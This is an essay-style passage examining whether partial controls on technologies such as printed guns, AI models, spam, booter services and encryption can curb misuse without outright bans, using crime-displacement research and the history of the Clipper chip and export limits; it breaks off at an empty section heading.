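# The inevitability argument in technology regulation and how often it held up

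## What is the claim that misuse cannot be curbed without a ban?

The inevitability argument is the claim that nobody can meaningfully reduce the abuse of a technology without banning the technology itself. If that is true, lawmakers can only choose between a ban and accepting the abuse, and partial controls are not a real option. Partial controls leave a technology lawful but restrict who may use it, how, or through which providers. They include licences, registration, checks on buyers, and duties on the companies that carry the traffic. The argument has come up in disputes over guns, encryption and email, and since 2023 it has been prominent in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI).

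Printed guns make a plain example. In 2013 the US senator Chuck Schumer backed a bill against guns made on 3D printers, machines that build solid objects from a digital file. The blogger guillermopower, in *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, took up the case again in 2026. Suppose a law obliged every manufacturer to ship its printers with software that refuses to print gun parts. The software would have to judge shapes, and shapes are ambiguous: a barrel is a tube, and a toy's trigger looks like a pistol's. Even a good filter would sit inside open-source code, which anyone may read and change, so an owner could delete the filter and carry on printing. The only thing that would stop printed guns, on this account, is to regulate the printers and their parts as if they were firearms, and guillermopower thinks the price of that catastrophic. So the printers stay, and the guns with them.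 (In its purest form the last step would be a ban on printers. A licence to own one is still a partial control, though a drastic one.)

That reasoning contains three claims that need different evidence. The first is that partial controls do nothing, meaning that people would print about as many guns with the filter as without it. The second is that only a ban would work, which adds that taking the printers away would reduce the number of guns printed. The third is that a ban would fail too, perhaps because people would build printers from general-purpose parts. The old slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns is a version of this third claim. The second and third claims contradict each other, yet writers switch between them.

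In a single post, guillermopower complains that only control of the hardware would be enough for printers and argues that even a ban does nothing for AI. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from others in real time, so it temporarily shut both models off worldwide. Sixteen days after the order, the Chinese lab Zhipu AI reported that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs, and guillermopower took this as proof that the capability had escaped. The order was written as a partial control, restricting who could use the models, but in practice it came close to a ban.

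The argument also treats "cannot prevent" as if it meant "cannot reduce". Guillermopower quotes a 2013 memo in which US homeland security analysts wrote that a law against printing weapons "may deter, but cannot completely prevent their production", and reads it as the government's admission that such control cannot work. The analysts' claim was weaker, because a law that deters some people reduces misuse. The inevitability argument denies that partial controls can do even that to any meaningful degree.

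### Two things that people call a ban

A ban on a technology forbids making, having or using it for any purpose, while a prohibition of an abuse forbids one harmful use and leaves the technology lawful. The "ban" in the 2013 memo was a prohibition of an abuse, because everyone would have kept their printers. A law against fraudulent email is another example, because email itself stays legal.

The inevitability argument is that misuse of a technology cannot be curbed without banning the technology itself. If a law against one abuse reduces that abuse while the technology stays on sale, the argument has failed in that case, even if newspapers call the law a ban. If laws against an abuse are counted as bans on the technology, the argument cannot be tested, because any rule that works will be called a ban and any failure will be taken as proof that half measures don't work.

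### An argument with two opposite conclusions

Even if only a ban would curb misuse, that does not settle whether to have one. Someone who values the technology highly will say that a ban would sacrifice too much and that society should put up with the abuse. Someone who finds the abuse intolerable can accept every step of the argument about filters and open-source code and conclude that the printers should be banned. They disagree about what the technology is worth and how bad the harm is, but often neither side argues that point because the discussion is all about feasibility.

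The economist Albert Hirschman studied this style of reasoning well before the disputes over AI. He examined how opponents argued against three expansions of citizenship in the West, which brought equal civil rights, then the vote, then the welfare state. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) set out three recurring forms of argument, which his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* developed. The perversity thesis is that an attempt to improve something makes it worse. The futility thesis is that the attempt changes nothing that matters, or fails to "make a dent" in the book's phrase (quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*). The jeopardy thesis is that the reform might succeed but would not be worthwhile, because it endangers some earlier achievement.

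The inevitability argument applies the futility thesis to every measure except a ban. Someone who also claims that a ban would fail is arguing the futility thesis without exception.

Hirschman noticed that perversity and futility sit badly together, since a law can hardly backfire and have no effect at the same time, and he thought that different critics generally made the two arguments. Technology disputes are less tidy. Cass Sunstein, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2013, found opponents of gun control using both. Guillermopower manages all three: controls on AI models change nothing, back doors in encryption leave ordinary people less safe, and treating printers as firearms would cripple a useful manufacturing technology. (The last is jeopardy only loosely, because Hirschman had in mind a threat to an earlier reform.)

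Many historical uses of these arguments were conservative, as the word "reaction" suggests. Justin Driver's *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia* showed that mainstream critics of the US Civil Rights Act in the 1960s avoided attacking it directly and relied on perversity, futility and jeopardy. But Hirschman added in a footnote that the arguments, especially perversity and futility, suit any group out of power that wants to oppose what the government is doing. He observed that revolutionaries, particularly in Latin America, had been even keener than conservatives on studies that affirm the futility of reform. Conservatives take that futility as a reason to leave things as they are, but revolutionaries can take it as a reason to get rid of the whole system. A prohibitionist who has given up on partial controls reasons much as the revolutionaries do.

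Later scholars have criticised or revised Hirschman's scheme. The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild (2018) both credited and faulted it in *How History Has Proven Albert Hirschman's Insight to Be Essential but Also Wrong*. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, kept Hirschman's focus on rhetoric but proposed a different definition of reaction. The scheme has a more basic limit when applied to the inevitability argument, because it sorts arguments by form rather than by whether they are correct. Sunstein credits Hirschman with showing that the standard objections are "often wrong", but some reforms really are futile. Recognising a prediction of futility as a familiar rhetorical move gives a reason for suspicion, but only the outcome of the reform can show whether the prediction was right.

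### The argument in AI policy

In AI debates, the inevitability argument is often about the development of the technology rather than its misuse. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies that build it are serving the country, and senators adopted these beliefs. This method is good for finding which ideas circulate but weaker for judging how much they mattered, since Leach offers representative quotations and no counts.

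Leach's main evidence for inevitability comes from Bill Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, whose chips many AI developers use. In *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and software crosses borders at the press of a button. He added that no nation, and certainly no company, controls a "chokepoint" to AI development. A chokepoint is a point that most users of a technology must pass through and where a few firms can enforce a rule. NVIDIA's own chips are an obvious candidate, so Dally had a stake in that question.

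Leach does not mention what else Dally proposed. Dally's written testimony endorses licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, by analogy with medicine, banking and flying. He was less firm when speaking. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he says such services "could be" subject to licensing "when necessary". PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* quotes him telling the hearing, "We can regulate deployment and use". Dally's view was that no country acting alone could contain the technology but that governments could restrict what people do with it. That is close to the opposite of the inevitability argument, although both use the genie metaphor.

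Senator Cory Booker also said that there was no way to put the genie back, but he said it at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally testified, so he cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed the idea of pausing AI development with "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the moment to a gold rush without law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to assume that laws to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen.

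The belief that AI was coming regardless seems to have ruled out a pause, but it left room for partial controls. Blumenthal opened the September 2023 hearing by promising that "there will be regulation", and he and the Republican Josh Hawley had drafted a framework with licences for companies developing high-risk AI, an independent oversight body and legal liability for harms. He also warned that AI would be harder to contain than social media if Congress let "this horse get out of the barn", so he treated the difficulty of control as a reason to act quickly.

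Some people who fear AI also doubt regulation. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) surveyed the reasons people give for not worrying about advanced AI and tried to rebut them. One reason is that governments will regulate the danger away. They reply that laws against hacking, computer viruses "or even spam" have performed so poorly that "it seems unreasonable to rely on such measures for prevention of AI risk". Yampolskiy used nearly the same sentence in an earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which also lists the sceptics' objection that nobody can control research or ban AI.

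Neither survey gives figures on spam. The 2023 passage also relies on the history of email in a chapter whose theme is that the past is a poor guide to AI. The conclusion that one should not rely on a law is milder than the inevitability argument, because it allows that the law may still do something. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also recommend professional norms, review boards and cooperation among developers, partly alongside regulation. Still, a reader who concludes from the spam precedent that laws of this kind fail has the main premise of the inevitability argument, and can use it to call for a halt to AI or to oppose any rules at all.

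### Five cases for a fair test

Testing the premise means looking at what happened when governments or companies tried partial controls. Five cases suit this test, though they are not a random sample.

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can open them, is the case that most favors the argument. It consists of mathematics and freely copied software, so if partial controls fail anywhere, they should fail there. Spam law is included because writers on AI already cite it as a precedent, and because spam is about as hard to police as any abuse, since sending a message costs almost nothing and the sender can be in any country. Robocalls, which are automated phone calls, resemble spam in most respects, except that every call has to cross a phone carrier's network. Comparing the two can therefore help show how much such a chokepoint matters.

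Drones raise the same problem in hardware. They are cheap, many people own them legitimately, and a pilot can break the rules while standing well out of sight. For DNA orders, the seller can apply the control, since companies that make DNA to order can check which sequence a customer wants and who the customer is. Partial controls are harder to defend here because the stakes are higher. A rule that stops nine in ten spammers does a lot of good, but a screening system that stops nine in ten would-be makers of a dangerous virus may still let through someone who goes on to cause great harm.

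## Does the argument follow, and how can it be tested?

Opponents of a rule rarely write the inevitability argument out in full. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Determined abusers will get round any partial control.
2. The abuse that remains is therefore about as bad as before.
3. Only removing the technology would stop those abusers.
4. Removing it is impossible, or would cost too much.
5. So no control is worth having.

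People who want a ban and people who want no rules at all both start from the observation that determined people evade rules. That is almost always true, but it isn't enough to support either conclusion, and it is as much a problem for bans as for milder rules.

### Who gets round a partial control?

The case for expecting evasion rests on ordinary economics. NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the US National Rifle Association, published a version of it about guns. People trade guns in markets and want them to different degrees, so a prediction of who will obey a gun law should start with how much each person wants a gun. If that is right, the people who care least about having a gun will comply first, and an armed robber is probably not among them. Evasion is a bigger problem with software, because one expert can write a tool that defeats a control and give it to everyone else.

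But many abusers are not very determined. A gun-rights supporter concedes this in the Cato Institute's *Gun Policy Is Hard*, which collects bad arguments from both camps. A sandwich shop that raises its price by twenty cents loses some customers, though not those who would have paid thirty dollars. Similarly, a background check may deter casual criminals but not committed ones. The opposite mistake is to assume that criminals are so half-hearted that paperwork will stop them. In 44.5% of US robberies the robber relied on fists, feet or the threat of them, against 41.6% with a gun, which suggests that many robbers do not need a gun. The mix of casual and determined people differs from one abuse to another, and nobody can work it out by reasoning alone.

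Evasion can also be easy and still uncommon. The law professor Derek Bambauer (2012) gave the example of internet censorship. Readers in China or Iran could get past the filters with proxy servers or with Tor, free software that disguises where internet traffic comes from, but few did. Using these tools could draw official attention and meant installing and updating unfamiliar software. Many observers concluded from the existence of such tools that censorship was bound to fail, but the censors wanted only to keep most people away from forbidden material. Bambauer called the belief that an imperfect control is useless a "myth of perfection" and thought it disguised the policy preferences of the people who repeated it.

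The censors' modest aim matters because other regulators cannot always settle for so little. Kerr, reviewing a book on who controls the internet, named four things that decide whether a law on online dealings works: whom it regulates, how expensive and politically difficult enforcement is, which side is ahead in the technical arms race, and how much compliance the law needs to reach its goal.

### How much harm remains?

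In the 1990s a group of writers claimed that no state could govern the internet, partly because anyone could move offshore. Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". A rule can work if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough. This rebuts the claim that abuse must remain as bad as before because some people evade the rule, but not the stronger claim that those people do most of the harm.

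In an invented example, there are 1,000 would-be abusers, of whom 800 are casual, 150 are persistent and 50 are expert. A control stops 90% of the casual abusers, 40% of the persistent ones and none of the experts. Each casual abuser who gets through does 1 unit of harm, each persistent one does 5, and each expert does 100. The control therefore stops 78% of the abusers but prevents only about 16% of the harm.

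| Group | Before | Share stopped | After | Harm each | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 800 | 90% | 80 | 1 | 800 | 80 |
| Persistent | 150 | 40% | 90 | 5 | 750 | 450 |
| Expert | 50 | 0% | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 220 | | 6,550 | 5,530 |

The number of abusers falls by 78%, but harm falls by only about 16%, so a minister defending the rule and a critic of it could both cite accurate figures.

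The answer depends heavily on how much harm each expert does. If each did 10 units instead of 100, the same control would cut total harm by half. At 100 units each, a control that stopped only ten experts would prevent 1,000 units of harm, almost as much as the first control prevents by stopping 780 people. A regulator who compared controls by the number of people they stop could easily choose the wrong one.

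Even so, a 16% fall contradicts the claim that things are as bad as before, and it may be worth having if the control is cheap. Investigators might also do better against the experts with 220 people to watch instead of 1,000, though the table doesn't include this effect.

### When one success is enough

Adding up harm makes sense when it is spread over many acts. It makes less sense for something like a deliberately released virus, where a single success could outweigh everything else. There it is more useful to calculate the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

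Suppose 20 people each have a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If a control cuts the number of attempts to 5, that chance drops to about 23%. The control removes nearly two-thirds of the risk, so "some will get through" is a poor objection to it, even when one success would be a catastrophe.

The formula can also favour the pessimist. If each attempt had a 50% chance, 20 attempts would make success practically certain, and 5 attempts would still make it 97% likely. The result also depends on who gives up. Suppose the fifteen people whom the control deterred were amateurs with a 0.1% chance each, and the five who carried on were capable people with a 5% chance each. The control would then have reduced the risk only from 24% to 23%, which is the same problem as with the 50 experts.

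A control can also work by making each attempt harder. If all 20 people still try but each now has a 1% chance, the overall risk is about 18%, lower than if fifteen of them had given up. If a control only reduces the number of attempts, the risk still accumulates over time. Five attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, bring the chance of at least one success to about 92% over ten years. Such a control mostly delays success, and the value of that delay depends on whether anyone uses it to build defences.

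### Would removing the technology stop them?

The claim that only removal would work assumes that people would obey a ban. But people who get round a partial control would have the same skills and motives under a full ban, so the most determined would evade a ban just as they evade a licence. The Cato Institute's writer estimates that Americans own about 300 million guns. If the government ordered confiscation and owners handed in 90% of them, which the writer thinks would be an astounding rate of compliance, 30 million would remain with the people least inclined to obey the law.

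Prohibitionists can reply that a filter leaves the printer in the owner's house, while a ban shuts the factories, so that over time even experts run out of machines and parts. This argument has some force where the technology is hard to make and wears out, but little where it is a file that anyone can copy.

A handgun ban could increase deaths even if everybody obeyed it. The Cato essay describes a magic button that makes every handgun vanish. Some would-be killers would switch to long guns (rifles and shotguns), which are between 1.5 and 3 times as lethal, and guesses at the share who would switch range from 30% to 80%. If 60% of the shootings still happened, but with long guns, deaths would rise if long guns were more than about 1.7 times as lethal as handguns.

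In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz described the general error behind such one-sided comparisons. He complained that writers on public policy compared an imperfect existing arrangement with an ideal one, when the real choice was between imperfect arrangements. He called this the "nirvana approach". According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his immediate target was the economist Kenneth Arrow.

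The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) opens with a passage that names three fallacies that come from comparing real arrangements with ideal ones: that the grass is always greener, that there is a free lunch, and that people could be different. All three appear in disputes over technology. An untried ban looks better than a tried rule because its failures have not happened yet. The ban's supporters often leave out its drawbacks, as supporters of doing nothing leave out the harm caused by abuse of the technology. And a ban that would work only if everyone obeyed it assumes that people could be different.

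This mistake is easy to make. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz had made it in a paper on property rights, published two years before his attack on Arrow. Avoiding the mistake doesn't settle any dispute, because an honest comparison of a leaky rule, a leaky ban and no rule at all could favour any of them.

The inevitability argument also usually treats the technology as fixed. In the 1990s many people thought governments could not control behaviour online because the internet hid who and where its users were. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, answered that the internet "has no nature". Its design consists of code, and governments can push for different code. Websites of the time could not see that a customer was a child, as a shopkeeper usually can, because of how people had built them. Lessig allowed that particular versions of the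 internet might be beyond regulation but denied that every version had to be. This reply is limited because a change of design only lasts if users cannot easily undo it, and an owner can delete the open-source printer filter.

When an abuser is abroad, states can also act on targets within their reach. Goldsmith listed local users, local internet providers, and the hardware and software that receive the foreign material. Pressure on these targets makes the abuse harder without acting against the abuser directly.

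The argument concludes that no control is worth having. Even if a ban were out of the question and every expert evaded the rules, that would follow only if partial controls did more harm than good. The Cato essay notes that murderers break the law against murder, and that nobody takes this as a reason to repeal it. But guns, unlike murders, have benefits, so a weak rule that burdens every honest owner can easily do more harm than good.

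### Where abusers go when a route closes

The example so far assumes that people stopped by a control give up. If most of them instead moved to another method, place or provider, the 78% would be illusory. Criminologists call this displacement, and researchers have measured it for decades, unlike most of the argument. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, distinguishes five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Work on online crime often adds adaptation, which *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) describes as offenders learning how a control works and altering their technique to commit the same crime.

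*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting or identity checks that make a crime harder or less rewarding. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for side effects. Displacement showed up in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. They think it happens because offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches or decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort. In 13 studies with enough data to work out a net result for a whole area, displacement was on average smaller than the gain.

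Older reviews had reached similar conclusions. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that in 1993 Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies. It also gives an example similar to the controls at issue in technology disputes. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had taken up other likely crimes.

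Police patrols give similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 65 studies of police work concentrated on a few high-crime places. Of 78 tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime, and nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to have crime displaced into them. But the average effect was small, especially in randomised trials, and one recent study found modest displacement. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 quasi-experimental studies, found that displacement was also uncommon over larger areas.

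This evidence shows that displacement does not always cancel the gain, but it is weaker on the forms of displacement that matter most for technology. Nearly half of the checks in Guerette and Bowers's review were for movement between places, and only 9% were for a change of method. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* treats the percentages as a rough guide because many of the studies had weak designs. Every study also misses some displacement, because an offender who leaves the area or takes up internet fraud drops out of the figures.

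The reasons street criminals stay put also apply poorly to the internet. Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to carry on, but even they prefer places and methods they know, and finding new ones takes time. Online, a single search may turn up a new provider.

The best measurements of online displacement concern booters, websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a chosen target with traffic until it drops offline. Running one is illegal in most countries. In December 2022 police in several countries seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects using millions of attack records and the visitor logs of the seized sites. More than half of the sites came back, in a median time of one day, but with 80–90% less visitor traffic. The seizures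 cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20–40%. A second round in May 2023 had little effect, and no reduction lasted longer than about six weeks.

The operators moved almost at once and their customers followed much less readily, yet the number of attacks recovered. Some of the researchers had helped the police plan the operation, which gave them unusually good data but also a stake in the result. The operation enforced a ban on an abuse rather than on a technology, and determined people evaded it easily. Efforts against sexual deepfakes look no more successful. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that activity moved between websites without slowing overall.

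Closing websites is only one way to disrupt a trade. Booter operators' revenue dropped sharply when PayPal shut their accounts in 2017. They moved to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient for customers. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) compares two ways of attacking illicit markets, one aimed at sellers' ratings and the other at deliveries. Disrupting only some deliveries was enough to make the market less efficient and lower sellers' earnings.

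### Five tests for a control

Most of the steps in the argument turn out to depend on facts, so each control needs the same set of questions.

1. Did abuse fall against a baseline? The comparison is with the level that would have been expected without the control, which may differ from last year's level. In the winter of 2017–18 Britain's National Crime Agency began to buy search adverts warning people who looked for booters that such attacks are illegal. For six months attacks on British targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries went on rising. A plain before-and-after count would have shown no success at all. Where figures allow, the thing to count is harm and not the number of abusers.

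2. Did the control cause the change? Police tend to seize booters around Christmas, when gamers attack one another most, so some fall in January would come anyway. Better evidence comes from a comparison group, such as the countries without the adverts, or from a change that only the control would explain. Vu and colleagues found that the 2022 seizures had a significant effect on one type of attack in particular, the type that specialists usually attribute to booters.

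3. Did the abuse move? The total across all routes matters more than the figure for the route that the control closed. Where nobody measured the other routes, an apparent success may be partly displacement.

4. What did lawful users pay? In 1995 the Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German law on pornography. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it cut them off for customers worldwide, much as Anthropic did with its two models in 2026. If a control drives out most lawful use, it is a ban in practice, and any fall in abuse that it brings is no evidence against the inevitability argument.

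5. Did anyone try a ban, or would one have done better? The best evidence is a real ban on the same technology in another place or period, with its own evasion, displacement and costs. A law against one harmful use does not count. Where no ban exists, the answer has to be a judgement, and a weaker one.

### Four verdicts

The verdicts depend on what counts as a meaningful reduction in abuse, and no single percentage would suit both nuisance calls and engineered viruses. A reduction is meaningful if it stands out from the ordinary ups and downs of the abuse, lasts beyond the first burst of enforcement, and is still there after counting whatever moved elsewhere. That allows four verdicts on each case:

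- Held: governments or companies applied partial controls in earnest, and harm stayed about where it would have been without them, or fell only because lawful use collapsed too.
- Held in part: the controls reduced the abuse, but only for a while, only on some routes, or only among casual abusers while others went on doing most of the harm.
- Failed: the controls brought a meaningful reduction in harm, and the technology remained in ordinary lawful use.
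- Cannot be judged: nobody measured a baseline, too many other things changed at the same time, or nobody enforced the rule enough to give it a trial.

A ban's record does not show which of these verdicts is correct, because the argument can be right that partial controls fail but wrong that a ban would succeed. In that case, a ban was not much of an alternative to acceptance.

Missing evidence supports neither side. An unenforced law doesn't show whether enforcement would have worked, and a threat that nobody has yet carried out provides no cases to count. For such threats, researchers can measure only a proxy, such as how often a forbidden request gets through, and a good result supports only a cautious verdict. The booter seizures, by contrast, are easy to judge. They cut attacks by a fifth or more, but for six weeks at most, so the argument held in part for that abuse.

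## Could encryption be regulated without banning it?

Encryption depends on a secret value, called a key, that locks and unlocks a message. For most of the twentieth century, governments had the best methods nearly to themselves, until Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography in 1976. Each person gives out one key for locking messages and keeps another for unlocking them, so two strangers can write in private without first meeting to share a secret. The methods are published mathematics, and a program that uses them can be very short. In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back fitted one standard method into a few lines of code, which opponents of American export law printed on T-shirts. Anyone can copy such a program for free, and nobody can recall the copies. The same is true of published AI model files. Writing encryption software without exploitable mistakes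 is much harder, and American intelligence officials were counting on that difficulty in the 1990s.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the FBI warned in a classified report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. It wanted to prohibit encryption products that police could not decrypt in real time. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute by Jarvis and Martin (Royal Holloway, University of London), describes the milder scheme that the Clinton administration announced in 1993.

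The scheme relied on Clipper, a government-designed microchip for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of an encrypted call, the chip sent a short block of data from which anyone with the chip's key could work out the key to that call. Police with a court order could collect both halves and listen. According to a former official, Vice-President Al Gore thought that key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

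Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, so criminals could use something else. The FBI responded by pressing for restrictions on encryption without a spare key. A prohibitionist would make the inevitability argument this way, reasoning that a voluntary scheme only catches people who don't try to avoid it, so the alternatives must be banned.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was concerned instead with encryption written by larger companies. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency accepted that criminals and terrorists would write their own encryption, but expected them to make mistakes it could exploit. Baker said the NSA would have taken a deal guaranteeing that no company with more than $10 million in yearly revenue would ever try to write an encryption program. Like China's internet censors, the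 NSA could tolerate a few determined evaders.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the phone company AT&T, found a way around the Clipper chip's police access. The receiving chip checked the block of data meant for police with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, then hold a fully encrypted conversation while police received a useless block. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, call this discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. But the administration kept pursuing the policy. By 1996 it was proposing that private companies hold the spare keys, an idea it renamed "key recovery" and marketed as a help to customers who lost their own keys.

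### PGP and the slogan about outlaws

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He had hurried to finish it because of a Senate measure, drafted by Joe Biden, stating that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Explaining why he wrote PGP, Zimmermann adapted the gun lobby's slogan: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." People often replace "privacy" with "crypto" or "encryption", but the original makes a broader claim, that a ban would take privacy from ordinary people while intelligence agencies and drug traffickers kept theirs.

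Americans could lawfully share encryption software with one another, but sending it abroad without a licence was a federal crime. The encryption program PGP soon spread worldwide anyway. US Customs began investigating its export in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The export rules also drew an absurd distinction between printed code and the same code on disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* had sold more than 1,500 copies overseas when the State Department ruled that a diskette of the source code printed in it was a defence article.

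The slogan was right that determined people would get strong encryption, but most people never tried. Schneier told Jarvis and Martin that PGP "lived and died on [its] usability", and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and supported Clipper, thought it "way, way too hard for the average person to use". Ordinary users' access to encryption depended mainly on what software companies chose to build into their products.

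### What the export limits achieved

The export limits worked on those companies. Until 1996 the US government classed encryption as a munition, and ordinary commercial products for export could generally use keys of no more than 40 bits. Each bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so 40 bits gives about a trillion possibilities. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations.

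Makers could have sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, but many sold only the weak one everywhere. Export limits therefore weakened the encryption Americans used at home, although no domestic law did so. Kehl and colleagues say that the government had a strong incentive to keep the limits to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad.

In October 1996 the administration tried to trade easier exports for escrow, letting companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, though in 1998 a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Eleven firms, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop exportable products, and more than fifty eventually joined. It is doubtful how many of them were committed to key recovery. Jim Bidzos, head of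 the encryption company RSADSI, an alliance member, wrote in The New York Times a year later that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's private lives.

Meanwhile foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not export. The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993 against 133 American ones. The count didn't measure the products' quality or how many people used them, and the association was lobbying against the export limits. But a presidential advisory committee found in 1998 that the limits had helped encryption firms in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. In September 1999 the White House removed nearly all limits on exports of retail encryption.

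The weak settings outlasted the rules by many years. A browser and a secure website agree on an encryption method that both support, and programmers had left the export-grade methods among the options. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone in the middle of a connection could make both sides use a weak 512-bit key. Keys of this type have to be much longer than the 40-bit kind to be equally strong. To demonstrate FREAK, researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's public website with about $100 of rented computing. Logjam initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

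The limits delayed strong encryption in mass-market products and left a security hole that lasted more than fifteen years. It is unclear whether they reduced crime, because nobody established how many crimes depended on encryption. Denning recalled that in the Clipper years the FBI "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". The limits may have been working, or few criminals may have been interested in encryption yet.

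### Why escrow lost

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why the government gave up on key escrow by asking people who had been involved. They approached 55 people and in early 2021 interviewed the 11 who agreed, asking each the same questions. They considered four explanations: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, lawsuits, deadlock in Congress and industry's commercial objections. They concluded that industry's objections were decisive.

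Officials disagree about how much the lawsuits contributed to the end of the policy. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal judge in California in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Peter Junger, a law professor, won a preliminary ruling over his right to teach foreign students. But a judge in Washington dismissed a similar case, and none of the three had reached a final result when the policy ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said that its briefings to the president never described the lawsuits as material. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the "main driver".

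Congress considered bills to tighten the rules and bills to loosen them, and passed none. McConnell called PGP "background noise". Expert criticism had more effect. In 1997 a group of cryptographers reported that nobody was able to build key recovery securely on the proposed scale. Jim Dempsey, then a campaigner at the organisation that coordinated the report, said the report stopped the government from saying "trust us".

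Industry argued that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could obtain the keys. Microsoft led the lobbying, mostly through trade associations. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, declined to support escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. McConnell, Denning and others named industry as the biggest factor. George was the only one of the eleven who saw little influence from industry, and Jarvis and Martin doubt that his post gave him a good view of it.

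Eleven people's memories of events a quarter of a century earlier are weak evidence, and two of the eleven, Bidzos and the trade association's Douglas Miller, had lobbied for industry. McConnell's account is the most persuasive because he had worked on the government's side. Baker adds a sensible qualification, that privacy groups could not have won alone and were so formidable because they had combined with Silicon Valley.

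The commercial case was largely an inevitability argument. Miller wanted to show that "the genie is out of the bottle". McConnell recalled a feeling in government by late 1997 that it was too late to gain anything by holding back American companies. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, had already called widespread use of cryptography "inevitable in the long run", though it wanted export controls relaxed rather than abolished. Baker remained unconvinced that escrow was commercially hopeless. He suggested that each country could have held the keys for products sold on its territory, but said "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim. The government abandoned the policy before anyone found out whether it would have worked.

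Jarvis and Martin think the defeat may have pushed the NSA towards secret methods. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, described the agency's efforts to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence international standards. The New York Times reported that the NSA had engineered a flaw in one standard, a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. If so, the standard contained a back door without the court orders and divided keys that Clipper had promised.

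### A door for investigators

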